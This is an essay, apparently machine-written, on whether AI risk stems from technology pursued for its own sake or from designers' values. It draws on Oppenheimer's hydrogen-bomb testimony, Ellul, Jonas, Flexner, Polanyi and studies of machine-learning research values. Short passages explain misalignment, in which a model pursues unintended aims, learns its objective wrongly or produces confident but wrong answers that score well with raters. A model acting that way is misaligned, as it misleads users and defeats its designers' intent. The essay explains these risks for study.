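# Technology for Its Own Sake, Designers' Values and AI Safety

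## The question and the terms it uses

AI safety is the study of how artificial intelligence (AI) could do serious harm and what might prevent it. People in the field disagree about where the danger comes from, and part of their disagreement predates computers. Critics of industry and invention have long warned that technology pursued for its own sake, without human values to guide it, turns out badly. The current version of this warning, which was the subject of a public quarrel in September 2026, is that the danger in AI lies in the people who design and direct it, not in the machines.

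*Views of Technology*, a chapter in the archive of the Gifford Lectures, divides the older debate into three main camps. Optimists such as the engineer Samuel Florman think technology is the product of human choice, expressed through the market, and has made people freer. Pessimists such as the French social critic Jacques Ellul see it as a force with its own logic, which people end up serving. The third camp sees technology as an instrument of power whose effects depend on the interests behind it.

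### Three claims

In arguments about AI, people often run three claims together:

- (a) Technology pursued for its own sake tends to bad outcomes.
- (b) The danger in AI lies in people, not machines.
- (c) AI safety should therefore attend first to the values of designers, meaning anyone who decides how to build or train a system, from the researcher to the executive who sets its targets.

They look like two premises and a conclusion. In fact a person can accept any one of them and reject the other two.

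The political scientist Langdon Winner comes close to being a real example of someone who accepts (a) alone. As *Views of Technology* summarises him, he argued that large technical systems make human activity fit their requirements, and that it makes little difference whether politicians, experts, executives or socialist managers are nominally in control. Someone who applied this view to AI would expect technology that has become its own end to go badly. They would see little point in looking for the danger in particular people, or in improving the values of designers whom the system would steer anyway. Other pessimists believe that the choices are real but expect people to waste them through greed, and they could accept both (a) and (b).

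A detective who investigates fraud might hold (b) on its own. She thinks that idle curiosity has given the world far more good than harm, and that a language model is harmless until a criminal gets hold of one. She sees all the danger in people, specifically users, so she would begin by controlling access and prosecuting offenders, and the designers' values hardly matter to her.

The example for (c) is a laboratory that stores smallpox. Its director knows that the virus is the danger, and she may be glad that earlier scientists studied viruses out of pure curiosity. She still attends first to how conscientious her staff are, because she can change that now. Someone could likewise believe that an AI system may itself turn out to be dangerous and that most technology built for its own sake has done no harm, but still put designers' values first because designers decide how long to test before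 release. This person accepts the recommendation in (c) but not the inference marked by "therefore".

The separation matters because evidence for one claim may not support another. A long list of reckless inventors would support (a), but the best remedy for recklessness might be inspection or law, which would leave (c) unsupported. In a column that Salon published in September 2026, the writer compared an AI company to a man who releases the brakes of a cable car at the top of a hill, and argued that the creators are to blame for any harm. This is a strong form of (b), but his conclusion was about blame, and a court can hold a company liable without anyone having a view on how to improve its engineers' values.

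### What "for its own sake" means

Philosophers explain the phrase "for its own sake" by repeatedly asking why something is good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) uses the example of helping people in need. Helping them is good because it is good that their needs are met, and that may be good because it brings them pleasure. At some point the person answering can only reply that the thing just is good. That last thing is good for its own sake, and the earlier ones are good for the sake of something else.

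In *Two distinctions in goodness*, the philosopher Christine Korsgaard (2012) separates the distinction between intrinsic and extrinsic goodness from the distinction between ends and means. The warning about technology concerns what builders aim at, so it needs the distinction between ends and means. Somebody can treat a machine as an end whether or not it has any worth in itself.

An engineer who wants to make a model faster so that a doctor can reach a diagnosis sooner is treating speed as a means, but if she only thinks it would be wonderful to see the model run that fast, and has never asked who will use it, she is pursuing technology for its own sake. Many engineers would sincerely give both reasons. By this definition, a company that ships a harmful product for money is not pursuing technology for its own sake, because the product is a means to revenue. Critics often treat the complaint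 about profit and the complaint about technology for its own sake as the same. *Views of Technology* objects that narrowly economic criteria have governed technical decisions, to the neglect of harm to people and the environment. That is an objection to pursuing the wrong end, and it could apply to a firm with no enthusiasm for technology.

An engineer who loves speed also has values. The encyclopedia entry reproduces the philosopher William Frankena's well-known list of things good in themselves, which includes knowledge, beauty and proportion, experiences of achievement, and adventure and novelty. Elegance, speed and winning fit fairly easily on that list. No development is literally without values, then, so the charge against technology for its own sake has to be narrower. Either some values are missing, so nobody asks who might get hurt, or other values outrank them, so somebody asks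 but loses the argument. These faults need different remedies, since a checklist may fix the first but will do very little about the second.

*The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues, 2021) examined which values AI research expresses, using 100 of the most cited papers from two leading conferences in 2008–09 and 2018–19. A team of half a dozen readers went through the opening and closing sections sentence by sentence and marked every property that the text treated as desirable. Performance appeared in 96% of the papers, generalization (success on cases outside the training data) in 89%, efficiency in 84% and novelty in 77%. Of the 100 papers, 68% mentioned no societal need and 98% mentioned no possible harm. None mentioned justice, autonomy or respect for persons.

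These papers were full of values, and the human ones were mostly absent from the page. Whether they were also absent from the authors' minds is harder to tell. People write conference papers to win over reviewers, in little space, and a researcher who worries about surveillance may leave the worry out because no reviewer will reward it. (That would be a case of outranking.)

Larger automated counts give similar results. Jiang, August and colleagues (2025), in *Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields*, ran word-list classifiers over 226,600 abstracts from 2013 to 2022 and found that work on computer vision stresses performance, generalizability and novelty. This method is cruder than reading. Birhane and colleagues had tried keyword searches and found that these favour the values that are easiest to spot. Markus, Gilardi and Stetsenko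 (2025), in *Societal AI Research Has Become Less Interdisciplinary*, classified the main question of about 102,000 AI papers from 2014 to 2024 and judged 12% of the questions societal, with no clear trend over the decade. Their definition was broad, covering health care and misinformation as well as fairness and safety. Even so, it isn't obvious that 12% is too low. A paper on faster image processing may turn out to be useful to a hospital, and its author may have intended that use from the start.

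### From the owner to the person affected

Several people and processes stand between whoever pays for an AI system and whoever it harms. A simplified chain looks like this:

owner → designer → training → system → deployer → user → people affected

Owners, such as founders, investors and boards, decide what the company is for. Designers choose the data, the targets and the tests. Training turns those choices into a working system. A deployer, such as an insurance firm, builds the system into a product, and a user, such as a claims clerk, types in a request. The result may affect someone who has never used the product, such as a customer whose claim the clerk rejects. One company can have several of these roles at once. For example, a developer that sells its model through its own app is both designer and deployer.

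The usual division of AI harms into misuse, accidents and harms with structural causes comes from two political scientists, Zwetsloot and Dafoe. Their *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019) argued that other analysts, who sorted harms into misuse and accidents, had left out the structural kind.

*Misuse* is harm done by a person who uses a working system for a harmful purpose, such as faking a voice to deceive a bank. It originates near the end of the chain, with the user or the deployer.

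*Misalignment* is when a system pursues aims, or behaves in ways, that its designers did not intend. It arises in training, as designers shape the system, but may become apparent only in use. Zwetsloot and Dafoe used the word "accidents" for harm from systems that behave in unintended ways, such as a self-driving car that misreads its surroundings. "Misalignment" refers to much the same problems but emphasizes the aims a system has acquired. The older term, "accident", has also caused confusion about blame, because some people take it to mean that nobody is at fault. In a reply to the forum post *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy* ("x-risk" is short for existential risk, such as human extinction), Rohin Shah pointed out that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing for them.

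*Structural harm* comes from competition, incentives or institutions, without any person or machine aiming at it. It has no single place on the chain. Zwetsloot and Dafoe illustrate it with the railways of 1914. According to a prominent account that historians still dispute, interlocking timetables forced governments into quick, all-or-nothing decisions to mobilise, which helped cause the First World War. The trains ran as intended and nobody misused them. A similar case with AI would be software that lets one state track another's missile submarines. The second state, afraid of losing its deterrent, might escalate early in a crisis, and the war that followed need not involve any AI.

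A single event can belong under more than one heading. After one of Uber's self-driving cars killed someone in 2018, commentators first blamed the car's vision software. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash, but that engineers had switched the emergency brake off. The engineers feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of closing the unit. The death can therefore be attributed to the car's failure to stop, to the designers' decision to disable the brake, or to the pressure they felt from the executive and the market.

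For this reason *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a forum post that Jess Whittlestone co-wrote, treats structure more as a way of looking at any risk than as a category of risks. If that is right, asking what percentage of AI risk is structural makes no sense, but one can still ask how much changing incentives would reduce a given risk, compared with changing the people. Zwetsloot and Dafoe start by assuming that in many situations a change in one agent's behaviour would leave the level of risk about the same. Anyone defending (c) must either dispute that assumption or show that designers' values can change across a whole industry at once.

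People also disagree about where the danger lies because they have different objects in mind. Swer (2014), in *Determining technology*, distinguishes artefacts, which a user picks up and controls, from technological systems, in which people are components and the user's will is not directly linked to the result. Writers who regard technology as an instrument, often a morally neutral one, tend to study artefacts, while those who believe that technology drives society tend to study systems. AI can be either. A person asking a chatbot for a recipe is using something like a hammer, while the chain from owner to refused insurance claim is a system.

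### How developers make a language model

AI differs most from older technology in the middle of the chain, where designers' choices become a working system. A language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, is a very large formula with billions of adjustable numbers. Before training, these numbers are random and the output is gibberish.

Developers first train the model on an enormous quantity of text, cut into short pieces that are each a word or part of a word. Given a passage, the model assigns a probability to every piece that might come next. A training program then computes a penalty of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the piece that actually came next. The penalty is zero when *p* is 1 and grows without limit as *p* approaches zero. The program shifts each of the model's numbers slightly in the direction that would have reduced the penalty, then moves on to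 more text. After a huge number of steps, the model can plausibly continue almost any passage, whether it is a recipe or a racist rant, but it has no settled way of behaving towards a person who asks it for help.

The developers next train the model on examples and ratings. They show it good answers to imitate. Then they have it write several answers to the same request, and human raters or another AI model judge which is best. For mathematics and computer code, a program can often check the answer. Since people cannot read millions of answers, developers often train a separate model to predict the raters' judgements and use its predictions as scores. Training then adjusts the model's numbers so that high-scoring answers become more probable. The score is a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in for what the designers want. If raters prefer confident answers to correct ones, training makes confident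 answers more probable, even if the designers wanted correct ones.

To guide the ratings, a developer may write a *model specification*, a statement of how it wants its AI to behave. Some developers call theirs a constitution. Developers can use it to instruct human raters, to set the standard for an automated rater, or to produce more training examples. It influences the finished model largely through training, and the model does not need to consult it when answering a question.

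Finally, the model receives instructions at the time of use. A deployer usually places text before the conversation, for example telling the model to discuss only insurance, and the user adds a request. These instructions affect the answer but ordinarily do not change the model's numerical parameters.

To make ordinary banking software refuse any withdrawal larger than the balance, a programmer writes a line of code for that rule. If the software pays out anyway, a colleague can look for the faulty line and correct it. When a language model refuses to explain how to make a poison, there is normally no such line. People wrote the training program, chose the text and drew up the standards for the ratings, but the refusal comes from a pattern across billions of numbers that were set by training rather than written by a person. If the model answers when it should refuse, the developers typically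 change the examples or the ratings, train it further, and test whether the fault has gone and whether anything else has changed. An article on HSToday, a security news site, likewise describes modern machine-learning systems as not programmed in the usual sense, and adds that such a system may learn its objective wrongly.

The Salon columnist called AI models "lines of code written by people". People do write the software that trains and runs the models, and they choose everything that goes into the training, but they don't write the resulting behaviour line by line. He may still be right that the makers should answer for the harm, but the argument would have to rest on their decision to train and release a system whose behaviour they had shaped and tested.

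## The case against technology pursued for its own sake

People who warn against technology pursued for its own sake seldom set the argument out in full. It seems to need four premises:

1. People who build technology mostly follow technical interest, so they work on whatever is new, difficult or elegant.
2. Technical interest does not track human good. An engineer can find a problem fascinating whether or not anyone will be better off once she solves it.
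3. Powerful devices have large effects, including on people who had no say in building them.
4. Builders who put off reflection until the device works have left it too late.

If all four are true, harmful devices get built along with useful ones and nobody stops them in time.

However, someone could accept all four premises and still expect the good devices to outweigh the bad ones, as they may have done so far, because "does not track" is a weaker claim than "works against". The pessimistic conclusion also requires showing that the harms count for more than the benefits, for example because people cannot undo them.

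The physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer's testimony about the hydrogen bomb is the usual evidence for premises 1 and 4. The mathematician Norbert Wiener argued mainly for premise 2, and the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum for premises 1 and 2. The philosopher Hans Jonas defended premises 3 and 4 and did the most to close the gap. Jacques Ellul replaced premise 1 with a stronger claim.

### The hydrogen bomb

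The Soviet Union exploded its first atomic bomb in August 1949. The US Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian body in charge of American nuclear weapons work, then reviewed its whole programme. Its members wrote in a memorandum on the review, printed in the U.S. State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949*, that they had been giving particular attention to a "Super", or hydrogen bomb, which could obliterate 100 square miles or more. The Super would use an atomic bomb, which splits heavy atoms, to make hydrogen atoms fuse.

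The commission asked its scientific advisers whether to begin an all-out effort. Oppenheimer, who had directed the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos, chaired the panel, and eight members met on 29 and 30 October. The General Advisory Committee (1949) reported that none of them would endorse a high-priority programme. They thought a concerted effort had a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years, but that only building and exploding one could confirm that a design worked. Once ignition worked, only the difficulty of delivering the bomb would limit its power, because the extra fuel was cheap.

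Six members, including Oppenheimer, wrote in an annex that the Super might become a weapon of genocide and should never be produced. They answered the argument from Soviet competition by saying that an American programme would not deter the Russians from building their own, and that if the Russians used a Super, reprisal with the large American stock of atomic bombs would be comparably effective. The other two, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, called the weapon "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light" and proposed that the United States invite other nations to join a pledge not to develop it.

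They were not pacifists, and in the same report they called for more atomic weapons for battlefield use and for studies of how to make more fissionable material. The Super competed for the same reactors, and Gordon Dean, who became the commission's chairman in 1950, later testified that pursuing it might have left the country with 20 to 80 fewer plutonium bombs.

President Truman overruled the advice and announced on 31 January 1950 that he had directed the commission to continue work on all forms of atomic weapons, including the hydrogen bomb. In the spring of 1951 the physicists Edward Teller and Stanislaw Ulam found a new design. The old design relied on an atomic bomb to start a little fusion, which would then have to spread along a tube of fuel, and repeated calculations gave unfavorable results. In the new design, radiation from the atomic bomb would first squeeze the fuel to a very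 high density, which made it far easier to fuse. The United States exploded a bomb of this kind in 1952.

In December 1953 the government suspended Oppenheimer's security clearance, and at a hearing in the spring of 1954 his opposition to the Super counted against him. *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*, the transcript edited by Polenberg (2002), includes his most famous answer, given on 13 April. He said that when people come across something "technically sweet", they go ahead with it and argue about its use only once it works. This, he said, was how it had been with the atomic bomb. Three days later he called the 1949 programme a tortured thing, but said the 1951 programme was so sweet technically that nobody could argue about it.

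Critics often quote the first answer as if it explained why America built the hydrogen bomb. The dates count against that. Truman gave his order more than a year before Teller and Ulam had their idea, when the only design available was the tortured one. The Soviet test is a much better candidate for what moved him. York, in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, a retrospective by a physicist who had worked on nuclear weapons, likewise places the decision among the alarms of the early Cold War, such as the Communist victory in China. (York thought that the committee's advice had been basically right.)

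The testimony is better evidence on the narrower question of why the advisers stopped objecting in 1951, but even there technical appeal is not the only possible explanation. According to the commentary in Milestone Documents' *General Advisory Committee Report on the Building of the H-Bomb*, Oppenheimer changed his mind largely because he thought the Soviets would inevitably make such a bomb. The two explanations are also hard to separate. The majority's objections in 1949 had relied on doubts about whether anyone could build the weapon and whether the Russians would have one within a decade. A design that worked for American physicists would presumably work for Soviet ones, so the 1951 idea weakened both doubts and gave even an adviser who felt no attraction to elegant designs a reason to reconsider.

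Oppenheimer was also defending his loyalty when he gave this account, and it helped him if his opposition looked technical and temporary. In an extract in Time's *The Oppenheimer Case*, a questioner put it to him that he had opposed the Super without qualification "at any time". He replied "At that time", and said the committee had made clear to the commission that its opposition could not be permanent. That is softer than the annex he signed, though his answer is partly supported by the annex, which said the world would be better off without a demonstration "until the present climate of world opinion changes".

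The episode therefore supports premise 1 only modestly, and premise 4 more strongly. The committee had seen that nobody could explore this weapon without developing and firing it, so the country would have the weapon by the time anyone knew whether it worked. Hans Bethe, another Los Alamos physicist, told the hearing that he and his colleagues began thinking about the moral implications of the atomic bomb only around the time of its use on Japan. But the advisers of 1949 did consider the moral implications in time, at length and in writing. Other people's values prevailed over theirs, which is a different failure from not considering the implications at all.

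The phrase has since become a standard charge against AI companies. In *the Oppenheimer Principle revisited*, written amid a dispute over an open letter asking AI researchers to pause, the essayist Alan Jacobs argued that the industry's leaders have a "trained incapacity" (the economist Thorstein Veblen's term) to think morally. In his view, narrow education and strong incentives have left them unable to see the consequences of their research. He offered little evidence about what these people think. He wanted the decisions taken away from designers, rather than designers with better values, and pointed to lawsuits as a way to do it.

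### Wiener and Weizenbaum on the pull of the machine

Norbert Wiener founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964) he described the "gadget worshipper", who admires machines because they escape human limits of speed and accuracy and who is impatient with people for being unpredictable. This directly supports premise 2, because someone who admires machines for being unlike people will tend to count it as progress whenever a machine replaces human judgement, whether or not the judgement was good.

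Wiener suspected a second motive, which he admitted was harder to establish in any given case. People want to avoid personal responsibility for a dangerous decision, and a machine that they do not fully understand, but presume to be objective, lets them do so. He compared this to the blank cartridges issued to a firing squad, which allow each man to believe that he did not kill anyone. Curiosity has nothing to do with this motive. An official might be thoroughly bored by computers and still be glad to have one make the decision. (Wiener's better-known warning, from 1960, that a machine may faithfully pursue a badly stated purpose, applies whatever the builder's motives are.)

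In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning a person's statements back into questions. He recounts in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) that his secretary, who had watched him build it and knew it was only a program, asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. Some psychiatrists thought programs like ELIZA could one day treat patients, which appalled Weizenbaum. He argued that there are things computers ought not to do even if people can make them do them. His objection applies even if such a program succeeds, because whether it works is a technical question that does not settle whether anyone should have written it.

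To support premise 1, Weizenbaum also described the compulsive programmer, who spends nights at the console and cares about the problem he is supposed to be solving mainly as an excuse to be there. Weizenbaum compared him to a gambler. He had seen such people at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, so the type was presumably real, but he didn't estimate how common it was. A programmer can also be absorbed in his work without having forgotten its purpose.

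Weizenbaum's rule was that researchers should avoid applications with irreversible and not entirely foreseeable side effects, unless the application meets a pressing human need that nothing else can meet. He applied it to speech recognition, which the military was then funding. He saw no pressing need for it and feared it would let governments listen to telephone calls on a huge scale. This fear was reasonable, but he seems to have given little weight to uses like automatic captions, which now help many deaf people follow conversations. His rule requires someone to judge in advance which needs are pressing, and thoughtful critics, like enthusiasts, can get that wrong.

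### Jonas on effects that nobody can undo

Hans Jonas's *The Imperative of Responsibility* (German 1979, English 1984) starts from premise 3. Jonas argued that older ethics dealt with neighbours and contemporaries because human action rarely reached much further. Modern technology affects the whole planet and people not yet born, its effects accumulate, and our ability to predict them has fallen behind our ability to act. Builders therefore cannot rely on foreseeing harm or, since some effects are irreversible, on correcting it afterwards. This is a more general case for premise 4 than anything in Oppenheimer's testimony, because it applies to builders who reflect but lack the knowledge to reflect well.

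Jonas concluded from this that when humanity's survival or character is at stake, people should give the bad forecast more weight than the good one. He accepted that a person may gamble with their own fortune, but thought nobody is entitled to risk humanity's existence, even for a very large gain.

An example with invented figures shows how this closes the gap in the argument. Suppose that 100 powerful technologies each have a 1% chance of ending civilisation, and that the risks are independent. The chance of surviving all of them is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. If civilisation ends, any other good the technologies do makes no difference, because there is no later period in which to enjoy it. Jonas did not use numbers, but his reasoning has the same structure, and it does not assume that builders are wicked or that most inventions are bad.

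The obvious problem with Jonas's rule is that people can imagine almost anything leading to catastrophe, including a decision not to build. A society that gives up a new method of making vaccines, for example, may not survive the next epidemic if it is severe. Jonas meant his rule for threats to humanity as a whole, which excludes most inventions, but he gave no clear threshold for how likely the disaster has to be, so two people who accept the rule can still disagree completely about a particular technology.

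### Ellul's stronger claim

The thinkers discussed so far blame the builders' fascination, evasion or ignorance of consequences. Ellul's *The Technological Society*, published in French in 1954, locates the cause in "technique" itself. He used the word for every method that people have worked out rationally for the sake of efficiency, including propaganda and office administration as well as machines. He thought that technique had come to follow its own logic regardless of what individuals want.

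Ellul argued, roughly, that once people can measure the results of two methods, the more efficient one wins, and nobody really chooses it, any more than someone chooses that four is greater than three. In his view, those who decline it lose ground to those who adopt it. He also argued that each new technique creates problems that require further techniques, as cars create traffic, which requires signals. Because thousands of people who have never met contribute small improvements, he thought, growth continues without anyone directing it. He quoted the French politician Jacques Soustelle, who said of the atomic bomb that since it was possible, it was necessary.

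This resembles Oppenheimer's answer, but the two differ about what would help. If builders go ahead because a design is sweet, more conscientious builders might hold back. If Ellul is right, a builder who holds back stops being a builder, and a less troubled colleague finishes the work. Claim (a) would then be true, and attempts to reform designers' values would be mostly wasted.

The events of 1949 fit Ellul's account well: the advisers objected and the bomb came anyway. But they fit an account based on rivalry between two states equally well, and that account is more modest, since it predicts that the pressure would ease if the rivals could reach a binding agreement. Ellul also qualified his own claim. In a foreword to the American edition he denied that the outcome was fated, and allowed that things might change if enough people became fully aware of the threat. That makes the position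 more humane and also harder to test, because a society that rejects an efficient technology can count as one that woke up. (How often societies have managed it is a matter for history.)

### *Magnifica Humanitas*

The most prominent recent statement of the warning is Pope Leo XIV's *Magnifica Humanitas*, a 2026 encyclical (a formal papal letter) on protecting the human person in the age of AI. In paragraph 9, Leo grants that technology is not inherently evil in the abstract, but argues that in practice it is "never neutral", because it takes on the character of the people who invent, fund, regulate and use it. That group extends beyond the designers to people who may never have seen the system.

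Paragraphs 92 to 95 contain the main argument. Leo adopted his predecessor Francis's idea of a "technocratic paradigm", a tendency to let efficiency, control and profit alone shape personal and public decisions. When technology becomes the standard for judging everything else, he wrote, it begins to determine what matters and what can be discarded. He then recalled Paul VI's 1970 warning that scientific, technical and economic progress will "in the long run go against man" unless authentic moral and social progress accompanies it. The warning combines premises 2 and 3, that technical progress does not bring moral progress and that a lack of moral progress matters more as people gain power. But as a prediction it has no date, so no run of good results could refute it.

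In the same passage Leo called technological progress "valuable in itself". This is compatible with a warning against technology for its own sake because, as Korsgaard points out, a thing's worth is separate from the way somebody pursues it.

In paragraph 95, Leo wrote that major economic and technological actors often control the digital world's platforms, data and computing power, and so set the terms on which everyone else takes part. When a few hold such power, he wrote, it tends to become opaque and escape public oversight. He had noted in paragraph 5 that states used to guide innovation and that private, often transnational, parties with more resources than many governments now drive it. This part of the case would hold even if every researcher at those companies had excellent values, because it concerns who has the power to decide.

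Later in the letter Leo came close to premise 4. He observed that even the designers of AI systems have only a limited understanding of how they work, and he defended prudence, rigorous evaluation and sometimes slower adoption as ways to let laws and institutions catch up. But he mostly criticised the pursuit of profit and control, and said little about engineers motivated by curiosity.

### What drives AI research

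Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose work on neural networks helped make current AI possible, said in an interview that short-term profits drive the research for company owners, while researchers work on problems that arouse their curiosity (Rogelberg, 2025, *'Godfather of AI' says tech companies aren't concerned with the AI endgame*). He said researchers have small goals, such as getting a computer to recognise things in images, and do not start by asking what humanity's future should be.

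The owner's desire for profit and the researchers' curiosity are different motives, and only the researchers are pursuing technology for its own sake. A curious researcher would continue a fascinating line of work that nobody will pay for, but an owner driven by profit would drop it. A tax or a liability rule might change the owner's mind without changing the researcher's. When a project is both profitable and interesting, it is hard to tell from outside which motive is driving it.

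Some people have more ordinary motives too. In *Prefatory remarks on 'Oppenheimer'*, the physicist and writer Nielsen (2023) recalled meeting a senior person at an AI startup who put the chance of human extinction from AI at about 50%. Asked why they worked there, the person replied that in the meantime the job paid for a nice house and car. This is a single anecdote from a party, although Nielsen had had milder versions of the conversation several times.

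Hinton spoke from long experience but gave no data, and some researchers disagree with him. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025), a position paper, argues that research driven only by curiosity is less common in deep learning than in pure mathematics or philosophy, and that the vast majority of researchers want their work to have some practical use, even if only in the very long term. It doesn't support this with a survey either. The two views may be compatible, since a researcher can hope her work will eventually be useful and still choose her daily problems because they are interesting.

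The study by Birhane and colleagues comes closer to evidence, though it is dated, since its latest papers are from 2019. Besides counting values, the readers graded how well each of the 100 papers connected its work to a need in society. Of the papers, 17% named a need without explaining the connection, 11% explained it somewhat, 4% explained it rigorously, and the rest mentioned no need. The typical paper justified its work by the needs of other researchers, which is roughly what premise 1 predicts.

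The readers had some trouble agreeing on details. When marking values in sentences, pairs of readers gave the same answer 87% of the time, but they scored only 0.45 on a measure that corrects for chance, where 1 is perfect agreement. They agreed much more on which values were the most common. Highly cited papers may also differ from ordinary work.

The same study complicates Hinton's division of motives. The share of papers with an author from a company rose from 24% in 2008–09 to 55% in 2018–19. If funding counts as well as employment, 79% of the later papers had a corporate tie. A paper might praise performance and efficiency because a researcher likes fast, accurate systems or because an employer wants to sell them, and the wording would be the same in either case.

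Nobody appears to have repeated this close reading on papers from 2025 or 2026. The closest recent studies count words or sentences by machine, and they suggest that papers have changed somewhat. Jiang and colleagues found that abstracts in AI subfields expressed seven of their ten research values more often over the decade to 2022, though this may only mean that authors had learned to promote their work. Markus and colleagues found that 8% of papers by computer scientists alone had a main question about society, compared with 35% of papers whose teams included someone from the social sciences or humanities. Yet papers by computer scientists alone contained 71% of all sentences on societal concerns in 2024, up from 49% in 2014.

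That rise may reflect changed incentives as well as growing conscience. *Dead Zone of Accountability* (2025) describes how the field now judges research by both its social impact and its technical novelty, and how universities evaluate AI faculty partly on impact. Even a researcher who cares only about the technical puzzle therefore has good reason to open a paper with its social benefits, such as helping hospitals. Projects that researchers abandoned because an interesting result looked likely to hurt someone would be better evidence of conscience, but they rarely end up as papers.

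## The case for letting curiosity and progress lead

Defenders of curiosity can accept that researchers mostly follow technical interest, but they deny that anyone should correct this by requiring research to have a human purpose in advance. The educator Abraham Flexner and the chemist Michael Polanyi based their arguments on how science advances, Samuel Florman on the value of making things, and the investor Marc Andreessen on economic growth. An objection that refutes one of these arguments may not refute the others.

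### Uses that nobody foresaw

In *The Usefulness of Useless Knowledge*, Flexner (1939), the first director of the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, recalled asking George Eastman, the founder of Kodak, to name the most useful worker in science. Eastman chose Marconi, the radio pioneer. Flexner replied that Marconi had added only the last technical detail, a receiving device that was by then obsolete. James Clerk Maxwell had worked out the mathematics of electromagnetic waves in 1865 and Heinrich Hertz had detected them in 1887 and 1888, and according to Flexner neither had thought about practical use.

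His medical example was Paul Ehrlich, who as a student in Strasbourg neglected dissection and covered his desk with spots of coloured dye. When his professor asked what he was doing, Ehrlich said he was just trying things, and the professor left him alone. Hospitals later used his staining methods every day to examine blood.

If one project in a hundred repays the cost of all hundred many times over, and nobody can identify it in advance, a funder who requires every project to have a foreseeable practical use may well reject the best one. Flexner admitted that dropping this requirement would support some harmless cranks and waste some money, but he thought the waste trivial compared with the benefits of bacteriology alone.

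But he chose his cases because they had succeeded. To show that curiosity does better than practical aims, he would have had to count the projects driven by curiosity that led nowhere and the useful discoveries by people who were looking for something useful. His own essay contains several such discoveries. Louis Pasteur reached theoretical conclusions by working on problems in brewing, and Ehrlich himself later searched for a treatment for syphilis until he found one.

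A more serious objection is that harms can be unforeseen too. Flexner knew that chemists' innocent work had led to explosives and poison gas, but held that scientists were no more to blame for this than for an earthquake. He may be right about blame, but the harms still count, whoever is at fault. Dijkgraaf, a later director of the institute, wrote that Flexner had "unintentionally enabled the nuclear and digital revolutions". One of Flexner's first appointments was Albert Einstein, who wrote to President Roosevelt in August 1939 urging him to start work on an atomic bomb. Flexner's argument therefore depends on unforeseen benefits outweighing unforeseen harms, and the pessimists' argument depends on the opposite.

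### Researchers who choose their own problems

Polanyi (1962), in *The Republic of Science*, asked readers to imagine a team that has to finish a giant jigsaw puzzle quickly. The helpers do best when they work in sight of one another, because each piece one of them places shows the others what they can do next. If they divide the pieces and work separately, few of anyone's pieces will fit together, and if one person directs everybody, the team can do no better than that person could. Scientists adjust to one another in much the same way when they read each other's results and choose problems that suit their abilities. A central planner cannot replace this coordination, since no single scientist understands more than a tiny part of science.

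Polanyi therefore rejected the British campaigns of the 1930s and 1940s to steer research towards public welfare. "You can kill or mutilate the advance of science," he wrote, "you cannot shape it." He had sat on one of the committees that listed neglected subjects for the Royal Society after the war. He found its list vague and trivial, and said the exercise had a negligible effect on the universities.

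He also recalled that in January 1945 a BBC programme asked him and the philosopher Bertrand Russell what technical uses Einstein's theory of relativity might have. Neither could think of any, and within months the atomic bomb exploded. Polanyi concluded, surely correctly, that Einstein could not have considered such uses at the turn of the century. But the staff at Los Alamos were already building the bomb in January 1945, so what people can foresee depends on when they ask and whom they ask.

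The argument is also limited in scope, because Polanyi explicitly set aside industrial and government laboratories. As the philosopher Márta Fehér explains, he separated pure science, which seeks truth for its own sake, from applied science, which aims to improve human life. Most work on commercial AI is applied. AI companies also keep many of their methods secret, so their researchers resemble helpers on a jigsaw puzzle who have taken their pieces into another room. In *Michael Polanyi on Freedom of Science*, a largely sympathetic reading, Hartl (2012) takes Polanyi's warnings about economic influence on science seriously but wants his main conclusions put more moderately. On that reading, a defender of Polanyi might have more reason to oppose corporate control of AI research than to support it.

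Even perfect coordination among researchers only helps them reach results sooner, and does not ensure that anyone will be glad of those results.

### The pleasure of making things

Florman's *The Existential Pleasures of Engineering* (1976) defends building as part of a good life. In the extracts on his website, *Quotes from the Works of Samuel C. Florman*, he wrote that "at the heart of engineering lies existential joy", and compared absorption in a machine to listening to classical music. He granted that such absorption can dehumanise someone if it dominates their life, which seems to cover Weizenbaum's compulsive programmer, but he thought a life without any of it would be poorer. The software researcher Alex Groce, in an admiring review, mentions a chapter called "Look Long on an Engine, it is Sweet to the Eyes". The title may remind some readers of Oppenheimer's testimony about "technically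 sweet" work, and so seem less innocent than Florman intended.

The obvious objection is that the builder has the joy while somebody else may suffer the harm. A weapon designer can be as absorbed in the work as a bridge designer. Florman could reply that the joy depends on the work's results. Policy analyst Adam Thierer's essay on Florman for Technology Liberation Front (2022) quotes him as saying that an engineer's main pleasure will always be to contribute to other people's well-being. If so, an engineer who learns that her work hurts people has lost most of her reason to enjoy it.

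Florman also denied that engineers choose the harmful ends that technology serves. As Groce summarises him, pollution and war result from public and political will, and it would be absurd and intolerant to expect all engineers to share one moral view. Florman wanted engineers to be moral, but he added that a system that relies on heroism is neither stable nor efficient. This is a good argument against leaving safety to designers' consciences, but it doesn't rule out moral direction, which would then have to come from the public. Florman did accept some government regulation. His picture of engineers as powerless fits AI badly, since several people who run AI companies began as researchers and now control the budgets.

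### Growth and restraint

Andreessen, co-founder of the technology venture capital firm a16z, argued in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) that growth can come only from more people, more natural resources or better technology. Populations in developed countries are shrinking and resources are limited, so technology is the only lasting source. Growth then pays for everything else people want, including welfare programmes. He also argued that builders don't need good intentions in a market, because they can profit only by supplying what others will buy.

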